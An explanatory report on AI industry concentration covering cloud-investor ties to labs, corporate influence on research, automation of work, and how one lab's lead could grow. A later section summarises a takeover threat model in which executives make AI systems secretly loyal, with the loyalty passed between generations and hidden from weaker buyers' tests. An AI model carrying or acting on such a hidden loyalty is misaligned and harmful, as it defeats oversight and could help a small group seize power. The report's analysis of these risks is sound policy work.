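The FTC's staff published a report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares and rights to revenue, and in some cases rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. The investors could also see sensitive technical and business information unavailable to other companies. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for the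 labs to change suppliers, and harder for other developers to find compute and skilled engineers. The report did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

The investments are less generous than they look because they require the lab to buy cloud services from the investor. An investor that puts in $1 billion and gets most of it back as cloud revenue ends up with shares and a large customer. The lab gets computers it could not otherwise afford, but it can't take the money to a cheaper supplier.

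People who think the big companies have captured the labs point out that the same company is often a lab's supplier, investor and competitor. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers may put their own needs first, or those of competing labs they have invested in. Amazon now owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud providers could also promote their own models to the customers who buy Claude from them. Anthropic says that moving its work elsewhere would be slow and expensive. Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

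One argument for independence is that Amazon and Google would hurt themselves by denying Anthropic the chips it needs. Either company would damage its own investment and push a huge customer towards its competitors. At the offering price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon has also built a data-centre campus, Rainier, dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models.

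This is a good reason to doubt that a supplier would cut a lab off, but a weaker reason to expect equal treatment. Google could give its own lab the newest chips a few months early and still sell Anthropic plenty of older ones. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a choice from an ordinary shortage. Anthropic's threat to go elsewhere also depends on another supplier having chips to spare, and Anthropic says that the chip manufacturer TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand.

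### Has a backer changed what a lab did?

In the clearest documented case, Microsoft's money affected OpenAI's commercial plans in 2022. Murati, then a vice-president, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before Microsoft invested again, possibly as much as $10 billion. Murati confirmed this in her testimony. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with corporate customers. The testimony doesn't show that anyone at Microsoft chose a research project.

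Microsoft also had a small part in the decision about when to start charging for ChatGPT. In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when the paid version would be ready. Altman said he hoped to have it by the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that sooner was best, and OpenAI launched the $20 subscription on 1 February. OpenAI was already planning to launch at about that time, so the exchange shows that Microsoft was consulted more than that it controlled the decision.

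Contract rights may have had a larger effect in 2025, when OpenAI tried to buy the coding startup Windsurf for about $3 billion. Under its existing licence, Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's technology, which Windsurf did not want. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI could not persuade Microsoft to make an exception, and the purchase fell through.

Attempts to influence OpenAI have also failed. Before Microsoft's first big investment, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, suggested that the two organisations work on "extending human intellect with AI" instead of beating people at games. OpenAI showed little interest and carried on with the video game Dota 2. In 2026, Microsoft's concern about OpenAI's sales through Amazon led to a new contract that permitted them.

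No similar case has come to light at Anthropic. In late 2026 it postponed pretraining its next flagship model even though it owed its suppliers minimum payments whether or not it used their machines, which suggests that it could still make that decision despite the commitments. But Microsoft's messages about OpenAI became public only because Musk sued. Nobody has forced Anthropic, Amazon or Google to publish theirs, so the lack of known cases at Anthropic is much weaker evidence of independence than a lack of known cases at OpenAI would be.

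## Does corporate money change what is researched and built?

A company can influence AI by funding some kinds of work and not others, without giving any lab orders. Critics claim that companies steer AI research towards questions that suit them, and that they steer AI towards replacing workers rather than assisting them. Either claim could be true without the other, since a company might narrow the research agenda and still sell tools that make employees more valuable.

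### Industry's share of models and researchers

A 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson describes companies' growing role in AI. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, the same amount Alphabet spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

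The three researchers worried that companies would favour profitable topics, and that academics without comparable computers could neither build alternatives nor check companies' work. In many sciences, universities do most of the basic research and companies apply it. In AI the same models are often used for both, so a company that leads in applications also gains influence over basic research.

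Companies still build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them alone and five with universities, while universities built one by themselves. The movement of researchers into industry may have levelled off. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025), a paper that calls for more US government spending on AI research, reports that 71% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022. The share was only slightly lower in 2020.

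### The study of company-funded papers

These figures show who does the work, but not whether company money changes it. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for differences in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They also collected about 1.8 million citations from these papers and 2.3 million citations to them.

Earlier studies mostly relied on where authors worked, but Gnewuch and Ruas used the funders named in papers' acknowledgements. They classed a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit, so the "Big Tech" in their title includes many smaller firms. By this measure, companies funded 0.6% of papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These shares are much lower than those in the *Science* article, partly because a Google employee may not list Google as a funder.

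| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | Average age of cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 4.8 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4.9 years |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | About 5 years |

The median company-funded paper gets almost twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit funding. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) reports a similar gap from earlier research, in which papers involving companies got about twice as many citations as others.

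The study's most quotable result is less reliable. Gnewuch and Ruas write that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each. It doesn't grow in proportion to the number of papers, so the percentages depend partly on the size of each group.

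Dividing a group's h5-index by its number of papers favors companies, because they funded the fewest papers. Suppose a group has 1,000 papers, and its most-cited paper has 10,000 citations, its second 5,000, its third 3,333 and so on. The hundredth has 100, so the h5-index is 100, or 10% of the papers. If four identical groups are combined, the h5-index of the 4,000 papers is 200, or 5%, even though the papers are cited just as often.

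Company-funded papers tend to cite one another, a pattern described in the study's title as "greater insularity", but the other two groups favoured their own kind more strongly. Gnewuch and Ruas took the share of a group's citations that went to company-funded papers and subtracted the average share across all three groups. Company-funded papers were 2 percentage points above the average.

Company-funded papers showed a very small preference for recent work. On average, they cited work about seven weeks newer than publicly funded papers did, and about three months newer than unfunded papers did. The paper overstates how much of the variation in citations funding explains. It reports a correlation of 0.133 between the two and treats this as 13.3% of the variation, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

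The sample also omits NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database lacked it. Gnewuch and Ruas had to substitute another conference.

### Why citations cannot show steering

Even a large citation gap would not show that funding changed the questions researchers asked. Companies may pick people who would have done highly cited work anyway. They also supply computers, data and engineers, which can improve a paper without changing its subject. Some company papers describe free tools, such as Meta's machine-learning library PyTorch, and researchers who use the tools cite those papers. Citations also measure the attention a paper gets after it appears, which is too late to capture steering that happens when researchers choose their projects.

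Evidence about which topics researchers study is more relevant. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 77% of citations in company-funded papers went to the ten fields those papers cited most, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones. A study by Joel Klinger and colleagues, cited by Ahmed and his co-authors, found that private-sector researchers specialise in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, and do less work on other methods, on social and ethical questions, and on uses such as health. This pattern could mean that companies steered research, but they may instead have hired people who already preferred deep learning. Deep learning also turned out to work extremely well, so some of the narrowing may have been good judgement.

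A convincing test would compare researchers who were alike until a company funded some of them. Suppose a company scores 500 grant proposals and funds every one above a cut-off. Applicants just above the cut-off should be nearly the same, on average, as those just below it. An investigator could then classify the topics and methods of everything the two groups published in the five years before and after the decision. If the funded researchers shifted towards the company's interests and the others didn't, the money probably caused the shift. Giving out cloud credits by lottery would be an even cleaner test.

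Both designs would miss influence that occurs before researchers apply for funding. Researchers may tailor their proposals to what they guess a company wants, even if they never receive any money. To detect this, an investigator would need to compare whole departments or fields before and after a funding programme began, much as the studies of the Bell decree compared patents before and after the government freed them.

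### The case for corporate research

Companies have given other researchers a great deal. Google published the Transformer and gave away its TensorFlow software, and Meta gave away PyTorch. Universities use both software packages widely. Several companies also release open-weight models, which academics can examine and modify without training their own.

Corporate research also goes beyond improving existing products. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of AI conference papers and 173 notable models, in which industrial teams were more likely to produce highly cited and disruptive papers. "Disruptive" usually means that later researchers cite the new paper without also citing the work it built on.

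Much of this work was also beyond a university's budget. Taufer and colleagues write that OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million to develop. Fifteen projects of that size would have used all of the $1.5 billion that US civilian agencies allocated to AI in 2021.

Universities can share companies' equipment, but this could let the companies influence what academics study. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that cloud credits give researchers tools they couldn't otherwise afford and may also draw them towards topics that fit the provider's platform.

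Companies have also benefited from public research. The US National Science Foundation supported Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning decades before AI labs made it central to training their models. Some good work needs much less money. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to carefully selected training data.

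### Do companies now publish less?

The case for corporate research is weaker if companies stop sharing it. The clearest change is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the lab had made it harder to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in an extract in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

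The rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. The research firm Zeki found that DeepMind was losing talent over the same period and suggested that the restrictions had made it less attractive to people who care about research (Fortune, 2026). But a quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic and another 14% to OpenAI, and neither lab is known for openness. They could just as well have moved for better pay or the chance to work on a better model.

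Companies also reveal less about the models they release. Developers published open-source training code for 4 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and withheld it for 80. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the AI Index.

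The company-funded share of conference papers fell slightly after 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), which covers 56,800 papers from five conferences, found that the share with an industry author has also declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The number of industry papers may not have fallen, because the five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies are moving to technical reports on their own websites, which don't have to go through peer review.

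Papers that reach conferences have become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that 64% of the experimental papers in 2024 shared their code and used public data, up from 11% in 2014. Openness seems to be growing across the field but shrinking at the frontier, where other researchers most want to see the details.

Chinese companies are a partial exception. Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist quoted by Taufer and colleagues, said of DeepSeek's reports that "the best way to learn about LLMs is to read papers by Chinese companies". Competition evidently doesn't make every company secretive. A company that is behind may gain more from attracting outside developers than it loses by helping its rivals.

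### The Turing Trap

The claim about workers concerns what companies build with their research. Its best-known version is *The Turing Trap*, a 2022 essay by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's, and Brynjolfsson thinks AI developers have become too attached to imitation as a goal. A machine that does what a worker does can replace the worker, who then loses bargaining power, whereas one that does something people can't do may make their skills more valuable, so they can still insist on a share of the gains.

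Suppose a worker and a machine together produce $100 an hour. If the machine alone could produce only $20, the worker could ask for up to $80. If it could produce $90 alone, its owner would never pay the worker more than $10. Brynjolfsson calls the second situation a trap because people who lose economic power tend to lose political power too, and may then be unable to change course.

Brynjolfsson blames researchers, managers and tax law as well as companies. Researchers like imitation because it gives them a clear target, and managers find it easier to replace a worker in an existing process than to redesign the process. US tax law also encourages replacement by taxing wages more heavily than capital. He thinks imitation would produce less in the long run. In his example, if an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job that existed, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and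 free time, but no vaccines.

In a model from a 2026 Anthropic Institute working paper, described in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026), when AI fully automates a task, all the wages once paid for it go to the owners of capital. The economists stress that their scenarios for the United States in 2030 are not forecasts.

| Scenario | Fully automated share of AI's work | GDP compared with no AI | Wages for cognitive work | Other wages | Labour's share of income |
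|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 75% | 8.3% higher | 0.3% lower | 5.9% higher | 56.1% (from 60%) |
| Extreme | 90% | 32.4% higher | 11.5% lower | 33.6% higher | 45.2% (from 60%) |

AI also does far more work in the extreme scenario, so the difference between the rows does not measure the effect of automation alone.

### A few companies' vision

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, explain why developers might choose to replace people even when assisting them would serve society better. They argue that technology has no fixed direction, and that the people with the most money and prestige choose one and persuade everyone else that it is inevitable. In AI, they think, a few large companies have promoted the goal of machines that match or surpass people. They prefer what they call machine usefulness, a tradition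 in which they include Licklider and Engelbart.

Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that higher productivity doesn't naturally raise wages. Employers pay for what an additional worker would add, which can be very different from the average output per worker. An automated warehouse with one guard has enormous output per employee, but a second guard would add almost nothing. Wages rise more reliably when a technology creates new tasks for people, as car factories did for engineers, clerks and repairers. The worst case is what Acemoglu calls so-so automation, such as a self-checkout till, which replaces a cashier without saving much.

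In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written with David Autor, they distinguish five kinds of technological change and argue that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. This qualifies Brynjolfsson's contrast between imitation and assistance, because a tool that helps a beginner perform like an expert also makes the expert easier to replace.

Brynjolfsson's recent research supports some of his earlier concern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), he, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study employment among workers aged 22 to 25. According to the paper's first version, their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, with no similar fall where they mainly used it for assistance.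 The study cannot fully rule out other causes, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. It also does not show whether a different kind of AI was available.

### Replies to the argument

In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that developers cannot sort AI into tools that replace workers and tools that assist them, because automating one person's skill often augments somebody else. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that knowledge, which hurt the drivers who had it and allowed many other people to drive for a living. A developer who set out to build only assistive tools could have built the same software.

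The same machines can also have different effects in different countries. Marciniak's review cites research in which industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. In Germany, robots displaced factory work without a comparable fall in total local employment, though fewer young people entered manufacturing. In Japan, cheaper robots increased employment because firms expanded. If institutions and demand matter this much, the vision of the companies that design a technology may matter less than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest.

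Customers also influence what companies build. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on what sort of economy they hoped AI would bring. Over half wanted to work with AI on something meaningful, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. A company that offered both would be following demand. Technology leaders also differ in their stated visions for AI. Zuckerberg, for example, has attacked the goal of automating all valuable work.

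Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that the buyer of workplace software is usually a manager, not the worker who will use it. Noble made the same point about machine tools. Competition among developers would then give managers better products without giving workers more influence over the design.

### Automated and assisted use of Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, offers a partial test. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task or mainly passes back results for Claude to fix, and as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn. PPC Land reported that augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude's consumer service in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025.

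Businesses mostly reach Claude through a programming interface, where automation is far more common. Anthropic (2026) found that automation there fell sharply by February. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified, so it may not mean that people had started supervising Claude more closely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small requests, and the index labels each as a separate task. Coding also continued to move from the consumer service to more automated workflows.

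The June edition rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than giving an overall split. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session took a single prompt. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, although it shrank to 0.26 points for Sonnet.

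This suggests that a product's design affects how much people delegate to it, which gives the company that designs it some influence. But people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason. The index records how customers use a product but can't show why Anthropic designed it that way or which alternatives the company rejected. Internal budgets, sales targets and plans for abandoned products would be better evidence of motive. The data also cover only one company's customers, and about 30% of the people in the survey worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

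Anthropic's workforce shows how hard it can be to separate using AI to assist workers from using it to replace them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour the company's employees worked. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, as one would expect if the tools were assisting them. Over the same period, junior positions became a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and managers increasingly looked for judgement and the ability to work independently. The same agents may therefore have assisted existing employees while doing some of the work Anthropic would once have given to beginners.

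## Could one company gain a lasting lead?

Leads in AI have not lasted long so far. OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other language model in early 2023, and within two years more than a dozen labs had passed it. But people did most of the research in those years. A lab whose own models do the research might improve them faster than its rivals improve theirs. The improved models would speed up further research, so a small lead could grow.

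### Forces that could tip the market

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares AI developers with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. In many of those markets, a crowd of firms lost money for years until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The paper attributes this outcome to economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from users' data, and customers' reluctance to switch.

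Economies of scale are as large in AI as they were for the platforms. A frontier model costs a lot to develop and little to run, and the same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their paper, spending on compute to train frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If development costs grow faster than sales, fewer developers can survive.

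Suppose, with invented figures, that all developers together earn $12 billion a year after paying to run their models, and that staying at the frontier costs each of them $2 billion a year. The market has room for six developers. If the cost triples to $6 billion while earnings double to $24 billion, it has room for four. If earnings instead quadruple to $48 billion with the same rise in cost, it has room for eight. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

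The company with the most customers can best afford to build the next model, so it can spend its revenue on more compute and extend its lead. Cheap alternatives weaken this advantage. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compares using frontier AI for everyday work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket, since cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. A leader can charge high prices only for work that other models cannot do well enough.

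User data probably helps a leader in AI less than it helped online platforms. A ChatGPT user gains little when another person joins, and Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement in models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans's result that if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, a follower can learn more from its next million users than the leader can from its own. Customers' reluctance to switch helps a leader more than user data does.

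The market's early history fits this account. The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as having a large technical lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons of answers, users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Although its technical lead had shrunk, OpenAI still had by far the most users and revenue.

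OpenAI also tried to deny its rivals money. In October 2024 it asked its new investors, including Nvidia, not to invest in competing labs. Nvidia later agreed to buy shares in Anthropic anyway.

Korinek and Vipra add an "intelligence feedback loop", which the platforms never had. A lab with better internal models develops the next version faster, so its lead can keep growing as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without people, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and its owner becomes a monopolist.

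### How automation could stretch a six-month lead

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival when it automates its research and starts to progress five times as fast. The rival continues at the old pace and reaches the same point six months later. By then, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The rival then automates too, and both move at the faster pace.

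The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, counting from the point at which the leader automated.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's position | Rival's position | Gap in capability | Gap on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 6 months |
| 3 | 15 | −3 | 18 | 6 months |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 6 months |
| 12 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 6 months |

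The gap in capability grows fivefold, but the rival stays exactly six months behind the leader, so anyone who measured the lead only in calendar time would see no change.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the AI commentator scaling01 distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. In the sixth month of the example, the backward-looking gap is six months. The forward-looking gap is also six months if the rival can automate immediately, but 30 months if it can't. Published estimates usually give the backward-looking gap, because estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

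A leak greatly reduces the lead. If the leader's method leaks after one month and brings the rival straight to where the leader was when it automated its research, the leader is ahead by only five months of progress at the old pace. Both labs now move five times as fast, so that is one calendar month. If the leak is partial, and the rival learns how to speed up its research but still has to start from its own weaker models, the gap is ten months of progress at the old pace, or two calendar months.

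The early weeks of secrecy are therefore worth a lot to the leading company. For a similar reason, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Most of the example's assumptions favor the leader. It assumes a fivefold acceleration, but METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twofold, which would turn six months into 12 months of old-pace progress. A shortage of compute could also slow the leader down. The example also assumes that the rival automates none of its research until it reaches the leader's starting point, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have been automating their research at the same time. If the rival's research were running at three times the old pace, it would reach that point after two months, and the gap would be ten months of old-pace progress instead of 30. On the other hand, the example holds the leader's speed constant.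 If each new model raised that speed again, the gap would keep growing after the rival automated.

### Using a model instead of selling it

Developers have always had access to their models before the public. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. The delay did little harm to other labs, because GPT-4 could not do much AI research.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined what might happen when models can do AI research. Apollo expects the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. A company that believes the winner will take the whole market may gain more by using its best model to develop a successor than by selling access to it. Outsiders might not know how capable the internal model was or that progress had accelerated.

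Withholding a model frees the chips that would have served customers and stops rivals from studying the model's answers, but it also means giving up revenue. Anthropic owes its suppliers minimum payments for years, so it would struggle to keep its best models off the market for long. Google could wait longer because its advertising brings in money whether or not it sells a new model. A company with a large older business might therefore gain more from secrecy than a specialised lab.

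A lab can also sell to a few customers first. Korinek and Vipra point out that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which gave those companies an advantage over their competitors. If labs build models as capable as they hope to, their choice of first customers could determine which companies lead other industries.

### From a technical lead to political power

Some leaders of the top AI labs say they already have too much power. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Angelo (2026) quotes a February podcast in which Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI. He said it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", with some randomness in who ended up leading the companies. He was talking about the influence of a few executives over an economy that runs on their products, not about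 a plot.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. This normally takes the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and workers, and their refusal has often stopped would-be dictators. AI systems that can replace these people remove that check. The paper describes three dangers: an organisation's AI workforce might obey one leader, AI systems might have secret loyalties, and a few people might have sole use of the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy.

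The length of a company's lead matters most to whether one group has sole use of the most capable AI. If many groups had equally capable systems, they could keep one another in check. Forethought expects the number of frontier projects to fall as costs rise, and a project that automates its research first might leave the others far behind. It could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. Access could also shrink inside the company. Hundreds of researchers now need the newest model to do their jobs, but once AI does those jobs, perhaps only a few executives would still use it.

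A secret loyalty could spread in steps:

1. A chief executive replaces most of the research staff with AI systems that follow his or her orders.
2. He or she tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the one that follows it.
4. An army buys a later generation to control its drones and robots.

The army would test any AI system it bought, but if its own AI was much weaker, it might not find a hidden loyalty. The company selling the system could be the only organisation able to inspect it competently. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so the plotters would not need to control every weapon.

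This account depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as cyber offence and weapons development, which Forethought acknowledges was far beyond the systems of 2025. Several of its routes to a coup also require armed forces that have automated much of their fighting. A lab without an army would have to hack someone else's weapons or secretly build its own. These are all large steps, and a company might lose a lead of a few months before completing them.

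Forethought thinks the danger is much greater with a single leading project but still serious with several equal ones, because the head of one company or government could misuse the systems they control. A head of state might also take over the leading project, giving the government the company's lead.

### How leaders lose their advantage

Staff who change labs have taken methods with them since the industry began, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. New labs usually have to hire from established ones and, according to Korinek and Vipra, pay a premium to do so. Researchers also prefer employers with plenty of compute, which helps the leading labs keep them. Departing employees' knowledge has become more valuable because labs now publish less about their best models.

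Rivals can also learn from the model itself through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, explains that this replaces part of the expensive work of discovery with cheaper learning. Sequoia thinks distillation is most useful for closing the last part of the gap, after a lab has built a strong model on its own. It also credits Chinese labs with excellent researchers and substantial compute.

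Following the frontier seems to be much cheaper than leading it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes some of the best open-weight models.

Automation could close off some of the routes by which rivals catch up. A lab that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who can leave with its methods, and rivals cannot distil a model they have no access to. The short leads of the past few years are therefore weaker evidence about a future in which a lab automates its research and does not release its best model.

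### The gap between closed and open models

Open-weight models give the best public measure of how quickly a lead fades, since anyone can test them. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed models on its index of overall capability. For each day in that period, it looked for the most recent date on which the best open model would have matched the best closed one. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these trials.

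That is a lenient test. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the gap rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, compared with 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the lenient test can count the two as level, while the stricter test counts Kimi K2.6 as behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4.

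*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the institute's own tests of hacking skill. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also had models try to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks by themselves. On one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

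The table combines AISI's estimates with those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the institute's research on the subject:

| Source | What it measured | Period or date | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
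| AISI | Hacking | Tests published July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These estimates show no clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the overall gap grew by a month, while AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking shrank. Epoch's October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap in hacking has widened again. The true gap may be larger than the table suggests. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. The comparisons also leave out any models the closed labs have not released.

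Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the leading companies' protection from competition was shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. The newsletter Interconnects, however, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. These views are compatible, because a follower can take over last year's work at a lower price while the leader earns its money from newer work.

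Lower prices help companies that trail the leaders. AISI estimated that one run through a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

A steady gap in months is less reassuring if the frontier is speeding up. If the pace doubles, a six-month gap represents as much progress as a year did before, which is also why the rival in the worked example fell so far behind. Epoch's second measure, the difference in scores, avoids this problem. By that measure, open models were eight points behind in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

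### Claude Mythos and restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

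The safety argument is a good one. Finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so defenders benefit from going first. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them. AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, but that time is short. In October Epoch reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

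The same restriction helped Anthropic commercially. Anthropic's staff could work with a model that competitors could not buy or distil, and the company chose which outside organisations would be secure first. Its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Restricting a dangerous model to organisations that run critical systems will often favour large technology companies, because they run many of those systems.

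Anthropic was alone at this level of ability only until later the same month, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later, Axios reported that Moonshot had a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks. Amodei could still be right, because general benchmarks are weak evidence of the most dangerous skills. AISI also warned that its own results could not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview.

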